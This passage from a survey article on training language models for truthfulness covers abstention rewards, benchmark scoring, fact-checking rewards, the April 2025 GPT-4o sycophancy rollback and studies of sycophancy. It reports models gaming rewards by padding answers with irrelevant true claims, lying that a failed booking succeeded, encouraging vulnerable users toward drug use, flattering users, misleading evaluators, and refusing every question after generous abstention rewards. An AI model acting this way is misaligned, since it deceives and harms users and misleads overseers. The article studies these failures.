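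The training algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each question, and GRPO compares the reward of each answer, $r_i$, with the average for the group:

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $\hat{A}_i$ more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose a group of eight has one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions. The average reward is −0.5, so the abstentions, which earn 0, are above average and training encourages them. If five answers are correct, one is wrong and two are abstentions, the average is +0.5 and training discourages abstention. Under the binary reward, an abstention always earns the same as a wrong answer, so the model never learns to prefer abstaining to answering wrongly.

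The model therefore becomes more likely to abstain on questions where its wrong answers outnumber its right ones. This removes the need for one of the two labels that R-Tuning requires, because the group shows how often the model currently gets the question right. Wei and colleagues tried adding a fixed knowledge label anyway, marking a question as unknown if the model failed it 256 times out of 256 and rewarding abstention on those questions. The results were slightly worse, which they attribute to the label going out of date as the model learns.

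### What the training changed

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on questions from CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets: NaturalQuestions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. They ran every test with and without retrieved documents. With documents, the Llama model gave these results on CRAG:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
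| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| SFT on the reference answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0.0% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| RLHF | 52.7% | 39.7% | 7.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

*The last column is what remains after the other two.*

TruthRL cut wrong answers by about 24 percentage points, while correct answers rose by about 8 points and abstentions by about 16. The binary reward produced the most correct answers, but it almost eliminated abstention and gave twice as many wrong answers as TruthRL. Two other baselines also did worse than TruthRL. Answers were wrong 48.8% of the time with SFT on the model's own successful reasoning and 30.6% of the time with a method that uses reinforcement learning to teach refusal.

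Without documents, the Llama model's correct answers on CRAG fell slightly, from 40.1% to 38.7%, while its wrong answers fell from 44.5% to 16.3%. Nearly all of that improvement came from the model declining to answer, as one would expect, since reinforcement learning gives it no new facts. Qwen lost more correct answers. Averaged over the four question sets, its correct answers fell from 22.7% to 18.6%, while its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%. On two of the sets, R-Tuning scored slightly better than TruthRL for Qwen.

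A model could reach a low error rate by abstaining indiscriminately, so it matters which questions it abstains on. On a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the TruthRL model abstained on 84.5% and got the rest wrong, while some of the other models got nearly all of them wrong. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems not used in training, it abstained on only 2.7% of the questions, and its accuracy rose from 83.0% to 84.6%. A model trained with R-Tuning on the same CRAG questions abstained on 91.3% of the word problems, although the original model could solve most of them.

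Three judge models gave the trained model similar scores, so the gains do not depend on the quirks of one judge. But all three used the same reference answers, so their scores could not reveal a mistake in those answers.

### When answering pays

The reward values determine how confident a model should be before it answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $k$. A model whose answer has a probability $p$ of being correct can expect

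$$p\cdot 1-(1-p)\,k$$

from answering. This is more than 0, the reward for abstaining, when

$$p>\frac{k}{1+k}$$

| Penalty for a wrong answer, $k$ | Answering pays above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

A model with a 60% chance of being right should answer when the penalty for an error is 1 point, because answering gains 0.2 points on average. It should abstain when the penalty is 3, because answering would lose 0.6 points on average. With no penalty, guessing scores higher on average than abstaining, however small the chance of being right. TruthRL's binary reward also favors guessing, because it subtracts one point for abstaining as well as for errors.

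Changing the reward for abstention also moves the threshold. With +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and $a$ for an abstention, answering pays when $p$ exceeds $(1+a)/2$. Wei and colleagues tried three values of $a$ on CRAG, and the Llama model's behaviour moved in the predicted direction:

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
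| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

TruthRL recommends the neutral reward because it gave the best truthfulness score. But the paper defines that score as the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, so an abstention counts as zero, just as it does under the neutral reward. A hospital that considers a wrong answer three times as bad as a right one is good would want a higher confidence threshold for answering.

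These thresholds assume that the verifier accepts correct answers. Suppose it rejects every wrong answer but accepts only 60% of the correct ones. With a penalty of 1, answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's confidence is above about 83%. If the verifier accepts half of the correct answers or fewer, answering never has a higher expected reward. Something like this may have happened when the researchers replaced the language-model verifier with a rule-based one. The trained model abstained on about 96% of the CRAG questions, got 3.6% wrong, and got almost none right.

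Rewarding abstention too generously can produce a similar collapse. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five training methods, including KnowRL, which gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. With those rewards alone, answering earns more on average than abstaining only if the model has more than a 67% chance of being correct. The model ended up refusing every question in runs that used the learning rate from KnowRL's released code, and also in runs that skipped the initial SFT stage. The model released by KnowRL's developers avoided total refusal but still abstained on most SimpleQA questions, and its score rose because the metric excluded refusals.

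### Benchmarks that reward guessing

An influential explanation of why hallucinations persist after fine-tuning uses the same arithmetic. Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong or blank one, so a student should always guess. They examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, could still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer containing made-up details. They argue that developers end up favouring models that guess, because they choose models and training methods partly by benchmark scores.

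For example, on SimpleQA, the benchmark of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, yet a ranking by accuracy puts it second.

Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring of the main benchmarks rather than relying on specialised hallucination tests, which the main leaderboards can outweigh. Each question would state the penalty, so that a model can adjust to it. In a later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of the time. They also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers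 inconsistent.

| Model | Accuracy, without and with the safeguard | Score with a stated penalty of 1, without and with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered every model's ordinary accuracy but raised every model's score when the instructions stated a penalty for wrong answers. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero when the stated penalty was 3 or 9. They were so overconfident that they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

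This experiment shows that a safeguard can appear to help or hurt depending on the score used, but it does not show how much leaderboards have influenced developers. The binary-reward run in *TruthRL* is more direct evidence about training, because changing only the reward removed nearly all abstention. The two findings are consistent, but a company can report accuracy on a leaderboard and still train its models with a penalty for errors.

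*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that binary grading rewards guessing, but argues that fundamental limits and flawed data guarantee some hallucination whatever the grading. Against claims of this kind, Kalai and colleagues argue that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining, even though no model will ever answer every question correctly. Their extreme example is a system that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". It would never hallucinate, but it would be of little use for most of what people ask.

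OpenAI reported that GPT-5-thinking-mini had an error rate of 26% on SimpleQA, against 75% for o4-mini. According to InfoQ (2025), a commenter on Hacker News calculated that more than half of the newer model's responses must have been "I don't know", and added that "nobody would use something that did that". The objection has some force, but SimpleQA is full of obscure questions, such as the years in which Santa Anna was vice president, so a model would abstain less often in ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that dividing answers into correct, wrong and abstaining is crude. A response such as "I would guess 1837" fits none of the three well, and users rarely state how confident they want a model to be.

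### Long answers and automatic fact-checking

A question such as "Who is Leon Wildes?" has no single reference answer, since two good biographies of him may share few facts. Checking a biography by hand is slow and expensive, so developers use automatic fact-checkers like FActScore, in which a language model compares each claim with passages retrieved from Wikipedia or the web.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, turned such a checker into a reward for reinforcement learning. Their checker, VeriScore, uses Google Search. It originally took about two minutes per answer, which is impractical when training requires thousands of answers, and the researchers, most of them at Meta, reduced this to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel. If the checker finds $T$ claims in an answer and support for $F$ of them, the reward is

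$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{judged better than the original model's answer}]$$

The first term is close to the share of supported claims, which the researchers call precision. The second rewards detail. The last adds $\mu$ if a language model rates the new answer above the one from before training.

They applied this to Llama 3.1 8B, after an SFT stage, and tested it on six sets of questions that call for long answers. GPT-4o compared the trained model's answers with the original model's:

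| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The paper recommends the version in the last row, which raised precision by 23 points and included more supported claims. GPT-4o also slightly preferred its answers. GPT-4o least preferred the answers from the version with the highest precision and the most supported claims.

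The researchers looked at those answers and found that the model was reward hacking by padding them with true but general statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes said that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

The formula explains the padding. If an answer already has $F$ supported claims out of $T$, adding a claim with a probability $q$ of being supported raises the expected value of the first term when

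$$q>\frac{F}{T+1}$$

This threshold is about 36% for an answer with 4 supported claims out of 10, and about 89% for one with 8 out of 8. A well-known fact about immigration law is almost certain to be counted as supported, so adding it raises the reward in both cases. A specific detail about Leon Wildes is riskier. Penalizing unsupported claims therefore discourages a model from inventing facts, but it also encourages it to change the subject to something easier to check.

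A claim that the search results neither confirm nor refute affects the score in the same way as a false one, adding 1 to $T$ and nothing to $F$. An answer with eight supported claims and no others gets 8/9, or 0.89, from the first term. If the model adds a true detail that no retrieved page mentions, this drops to 0.80, as it would for an invented detail. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses this kind of reward as a baseline, likewise credits a claim only if retrieved evidence supports it. A model trained this way learns to say what is well documented, which overlaps with what is true but leaves out recent events, unpublished results and people about whom little has been written. It can also learn to repeat a falsehood if the retrieved pages support it.

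Chen and colleagues did not have people check their results, citing an estimated cost of $4 per answer. They used VeriScore for both training and testing, though with different language models inside it, so the 23-point gain could partly come from the model learning to write in ways that VeriScore scores highly.

Attempts to reproduce such gains have had limited success. Amatya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with each of their five methods, including Chen and colleagues', and compared the results on the same tests. Apart from two results on long answers, no method was significantly better than the untrained model. When they reran Chen and colleagues' method in a setting closer to the original, precision on biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the number of supported claims fell. But this rerun used a tenth of the original training and updated only a small set of added parameters,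 so it is weak evidence of what the full method can do.

Their finding about relevance is harder to dismiss. In their version of Chen and colleagues' method, 36% of the biographies contained supported claims that were irrelevant to the question. When they stopped counting such claims, precision fell by 4 to 15 points for every method that wrote long answers. They also found that changing the evidence source or the language model used as a judge affected the scores more than any of the training methods did.

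### Demonstrations against rewards when both have perfect labels

Some fields have exact graders, which avoid these disputes over evidence. In mathematics, formal proof checkers such as Lean supply truth labels because they accept a proof only if every step follows from the rules. A developer with both an exact grader and perfect demonstrations can compare SFT with reinforcement learning without errors in the grades or demonstrations distorting the result.

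Sagtani and Garg (2026) set up such a comparison in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They generated 1,877 synthetic tasks in which a model had to diagnose a failed training run from its settings and logs, calculate quantities such as the true batch size, and correct the settings. The program that generated the tasks also supplied the correct answers. A grader compared the model's response with these answers and gave partial credit for each part. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on 1,200 of the tasks.

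| Training | Hard tasks | Tasks with unfamiliar wording and settings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| SFT only | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 0.830 | 0.858 |

Demonstrations accounted for almost all of the improvement. In the comparison the researchers specified in advance, reinforcement learning after SFT added 0.22 points out of 100 on the hard tasks (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.51) and 0.33 points on the tasks with unfamiliar wording and settings (0.02 to 0.68).

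Sagtani and Garg suggest that this was because the model's remaining mistakes were consistent. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks that it had not fully solved after SFT, it got exactly the same score in all three attempts. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of answers, so if all the answers earn the same reward, every $\hat{A}_i$ is zero.

The result covers only one small model on one kind of synthetic task, with 60 steps of reinforcement learning and a single training run. Sagtani and Garg point out that perfect demonstrations favour SFT, and that longer training or a larger model could change the outcome.

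On CRAG, by contrast, SFT on correct answers made the Llama model wrong more often, and reinforcement learning did much better. The questions probably explain the difference. A diagnosis task includes the settings and logs needed to work out the answer, so a demonstration can teach a procedure the model can reuse. The answer to a trivia question may be a fact the model never learned, in which case a demonstration teaches it to guess. The diagnosis grader also gave no credit for abstaining, so that study did not test the ability that TruthRL improved most.

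## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: approval in place of truth

Most requests to a chatbot have no reference answer that a verifier could use to compute a reward, but users rate some of the chatbot's responses for free. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on such ratings when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The updated model was so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew it within days. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

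OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called it "relatively thin". He preferred the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which described the training, the tests and the decision to launch.

### What changed in training

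OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with SFT, then with reinforcement learning that combines several reward signals. According to OpenAI, these signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The weight on each signal helps determine how the model behaves.

The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including changes to memory and more recent data. Another change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so they had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

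A made-up example shows how a change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.5 points above an agreeable one, and user ratings score the agreeable one 1 point higher. With weights of 1 on the main signal and 0.2 on the ratings, the candid answer leads by 0.3 points. With weights of 0.8 and 0.6, the agreeable answer leads by 0.2. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer and the KL penalty weight $\beta$ is 0.1, the fully optimised model would give the agreeable answer about 5% of the time under the first weights and 88% under the second.

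OpenAI did not publish the real weights. It called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account reports a test that removed one change at a time. User ratings probably contributed to the sycophancy, but OpenAI has not shown how much.

### Why the update passed its tests

Before the launch, the new model generally did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test prompts, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not specifically report sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test that measured it. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' concerns because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

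The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. A model that had learned to win approval would probably do well on all of these. Casper and colleagues had warned of such correlated failures in 2023.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

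OpenAI then changed its launch process. It had used tests of hallucination and deception mostly to track progress, not to stop a launch. It committed to blocking launches over such problems, even when the only evidence was testers' judgment and the A/B results looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its pre-launch checks and planned an extra trial phase for volunteers.

In its first account, OpenAI also promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight. This could help when people come to regret following an answer, but a user who never discovers that an answer was false may stay satisfied with it.

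Neither account reports whether the update made more factual errors than the previous version. The incident shows that users can approve of a model that behaves in ways its developer does not want. The evidence that approval also favours false statements comes from experiments, several of which predate the update.

### Agreement in preference data

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) showed that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were sycophantic. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, the accuracy of Meta's Llama 2 fell by up to 27%.

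To find out whether human feedback encouraged this, they took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the public Anthropic dataset that Li and colleagues also used. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then predicted which answer the labeler had chosen:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

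Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is the regression's fitted weight for that feature. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out data, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer labelers preferred. Labelers also favoured truthful answers. A single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by at most about 6 percentage points, but RLHF can greatly amplify a preference of that size.

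The same researchers also tested cases where agreeing with the user conflicts with telling the truth. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. A model made 4,096 attempts at a persuasive sycophantic answer to each prompt, and a reward model selected one. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored these answers above a bare correction 95% of the time, partly because the bare correction gave no explanation. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

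Crowdworkers, people hired online for short tasks, also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. Because they could not search the web and were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs, their errors came from failing to see which answer was true, not from wanting to hear that they were right.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, repeated the analysis of preference data but separated valid user claims from invalid ones, because agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic. A language model judged whether each user's claim was valid, then how far each answer agreed with it. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable answer was preferred than the less agreeable one.

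| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as users | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Labelers in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

People often favoured agreement where it was appropriate, which weakens the claim that human feedback simply teaches models to flatter. A reward model trained on such data could still learn to score agreement highly in general, even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it by training models on the data.

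### Factual errors in assertive answers

An answer can also win approval through its tone. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, first examined how much factual errors lowered people's overall ratings. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 outputs for ten kinds of error, and another group rated the same outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

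In a second experiment, they gave models hidden instructions to answer in different styles. One told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another told it to be cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers checked the answers for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The results below leave out refusals:

| Style | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
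|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found more errors in the assertive answers than in either of the other two styles, but the crowdworkers found fewer. A reward model trained on the crowdworkers' labels would have learned to favor the assertive style, even though it was the least accurate.

The researchers checked 300 answers across five styles. If they divided them evenly, they checked about 60 per style, and each error rate rests on about 15 errors or fewer. They also knew what they were looking for and did not consider their own labels strictly unbiased. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes. These problems make the exact rates uncertain, but they do not easily explain why the crowdworkers ranked the styles in the opposite order from the researchers.

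The crowdworkers had good instructions, which were to judge factual accuracy separately from other qualities and to check it using Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for checking two answers for seven kinds of error, and the median pay across the experiments was just over £13 an hour. At that rate, a crowdworker spent less than three minutes on each pair. WebGPT's labelers took about ten minutes per comparison and had the relevant passages in front of them.

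Hosking and colleagues also found that more assertive answers got higher overall ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the other models at the same rated quality. This suggests that RLHF increases assertiveness, but they treat the evidence as preliminary because the models differed in many other ways.

### Hired labelers and users

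OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings came from users, while the labels in most earlier experiments came from hired labelers. A developer can choose labelers, train them, pay them to look things up and tell them to skip questions they do not understand. Labelers also usually have no stake in the answer. Users have no instructions, choose which answers to rate and often want a particular answer to be true. They know what they meant to ask and may later find out whether the advice worked, but they usually rate the answer before then.

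The Meta study offers some evidence on how users and crowdworkers differ as judges. Across all claims, users of Chatbot Arena favoured agreement slightly less than the HH-RLHF crowdworkers did. But as the stakes of the user's claim rose from low to high, the preference for agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points among the users and fell from 12.5 to 2.9 among the crowdworkers. The two datasets contain different questions and answers, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of who is judging. The crowdworkers were also partly in the position of users, because they chose answers as if they had written the requests themselves.

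A model can also tailor its answers to a user in ways it usually can't to a labeler, because the conversation shows what the user believes and wants, while the model generally has no information about the labeler. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) argues that a model trained on labelers' feedback can therefore exploit only weaknesses that labelers share, while one trained on users' feedback can learn to exploit the weaknesses of particular users.

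They tested this by training Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Language models played the users and supplied the ratings. In one scenario, a user asked for help booking a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give poor ratings to answers that mentioned the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The model started out well behaved, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

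In another scenario, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drug use. The researchers had only some users reward encouragement, and described those users to the model as gullible or dependent on the therapist. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect persisted when the descriptions no longer said that the users were gullible. Such behaviour would barely change an average over all users, and in the 2% case the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

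Two remedies had limited success. Mixing in ordinary safety data improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. Having GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, this filtering stopped the model from lying about success, but the model then learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

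Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment shows what training on such ratings can do to a model, not how often real users give them. In their booking scenario, the tool's log records whether the booking went through, so a developer could check the model's statements against the log and penalise the lie whatever the user thought of it.

### Sycophancy in current models

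Bhattacharjee and colleagues recently wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw out inappropriate agreement and sent them to 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across the models. It averaged 34.2% when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it.

Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate in every model, by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 points for GPT-4o mini. This fits OpenAI's observation that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

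*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) studied how eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, respond when a user pushes back. On 240 moral scenarios, the effect depended heavily on the type of pushback. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 4.7 points more often when the user mildly questioned the answer. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13.1 and 21.7 points. Claude Opus 5 did not yield to either.

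Changing an answer under pressure is not always a fault, as their arithmetic problems show. When challenged, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often wrote out the calculation again, and it abandoned wrong answers far more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any work, and when the user stated the opposite answer, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. A test that counted only how often models changed their answers would not distinguish these two behaviours.

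Newer models are not always less sycophantic. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 models average sycophancy scores of 1.43, 1.83 and 1.48, where a higher score means more sycophancy. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared 102 models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time.

Conlon and Schwardmann also questioned whether users want ever more agreement. In their experiment, 1,500 people made decisions such as how to invest money, some of them after talking to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's initial inclination. For a version prompted to be more sycophantic, the difference was 59 points. People found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. On questions with a correct answer, talking to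 the ordinary chatbot made people slightly more accurate than having no chatbot.

This seems to conflict with OpenAI's A/B test, in which users liked the more sycophantic model. People may like some agreement but dislike a lot of it, and the prompted version was much more sycophantic than existing models. They may also judge a chatbot differently after using it to make a decision than after reading one pleasant reply. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives more reason to doubt users' judgment, describing research in which people trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

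### How far developers can correct it

When a user repeats a common misconception, someone else usually knows the truth, so a developer can write clearer instructions for labelers, build a test with known answers, or collect examples in which the right response is to disagree. Several results support this view that sycophancy is mostly a problem of which labels a developer chooses to collect.

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a training reward. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the sycophancy score on a fixed set of prompts fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.040 for the version that reasons before answering. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers from the main model were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. OpenAI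 later worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that this work made responses that fell short of the company's standards 65 to 80% less common.

Making a model less sycophantic does not by itself give it more knowledge. On SimpleQA without web access, the main GPT-5 model answered 46% of questions correctly, and GPT-4o answered 44%. On prompts typical of ChatGPT, the GPT-5 model made 26% fewer factual errors per claim than GPT-4o, but OpenAI had also trained it specifically to hallucinate less.

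*GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, accepts that the change was a large improvement but raises the concern that penalising obvious sycophancy will eventually teach models to hide it. OpenAI's figures cannot rule this out, because they count only the sycophancy that its scoring method detects. The booking experiment is a small example of the problem, since the filter removed the obvious lie and the model found a less obvious way to avoid a bad rating.

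Sharma and colleagues measured how much a developer can gain from better instructions and how much from truth labels. They had a sycophantic model write up to 4,096 answers to each misconception and used different reward models to pick the best. Telling the Claude 2 reward model that the user wanted the truth made it choose truthful answers somewhat more often, with no new data. An ideal reward model that always preferred the truth did much better. On the hardest misconceptions, it chose a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time, compared with about 75% for the ordinary reward model. In those 25% of cases, presumably none of the answers was truthful.

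Much of that gap can be corrected, because all 266 misconceptions had known answers and the crowdworkers who misjudged them had no web access. A developer who trained a model to disagree more often without labels for which claims are true would also teach it to reject users' valid corrections. The tests also depend on knowing which claims are true. The Meta researchers' grader agreed with human judgments about 92% of the time, but it first had to establish whether the user's claim was valid. Where experts disagreed, it could only mark the claim as contested. A developer can teach a model to describe such a disagreement, but has no label for which side is right.

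## The dispute over whether RLHF teaches models to mislead evaluators

Wen and colleagues hired evaluators who, unlike many users, had no reason to want a particular answer to be true, and paid them more for accurate judgments. Even so, the evaluators approved more of the model's wrong answers after RLHF than before. Researchers often cite the experiment as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. But a later reanalysis of the code found that during training, neither the reward model nor the language model received most of the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones.

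Wen and colleagues called the effect "U-Sophistry", for unintended sophistry. In earlier experiments, researchers had made models misleading on purpose, for example by telling them to deceive people or training them on malicious examples. Wen and colleagues wanted to find out whether standard training would make a model misleading unintentionally, and the dispute is mostly about whether the training they used was standard.

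### Two tasks and three ways of rewarding answers

The researchers needed questions with known answers to compare approval with correctness. For reading comprehension, they used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. They kept two of the four options for each question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct option. The model had to pick an option and write an argument for it.

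For programming, they used APPS, a set of algorithmic problems. Each problem has an average of 34 unit tests, which run a program on a given input and check its output. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of its problem's tests.

The reading model was Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on 531 demonstrations, and the programming model was DeepSeek-Coder 7B, fine-tuned on 2,148. Reinforcement learning then used one of three training rewards:

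| Setting | Training reward |
|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | A reward model trained on 8,525 human judgments of answers and arguments |
| Reading, general | A reward model trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena |
| Programming | One point if the program passes the two easiest unit tests |

The programming reward approximates evaluators' judgments but is not trained on them. In a pilot study, people checking a program wrote an average of 2.4 tests, all with simple inputs. The correlation between the reward, which is based on two tests, and evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between evaluators. The correlation between true correctness and those verdicts was only 0.49.

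To measure approval, Wen and colleagues recruited 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, then dropped those who did badly or carelessly in a training round, including some who simply agreed with the model. This left 35 readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and 10 programmers, all students with Python experience. Readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, while programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests. No evaluator knew whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning, and none judged the same question twice.

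Three minutes is very little time for this task. A 5,000-token passage has roughly 3,800 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The readers had the information they needed but had time to look up only a small part of it.

### More approval, but not more correct answers

Evaluators approved more answers after reinforcement learning in all three settings, but correctness barely changed. It fell by 1.8 percentage points in the general reading setting.

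| Setting | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

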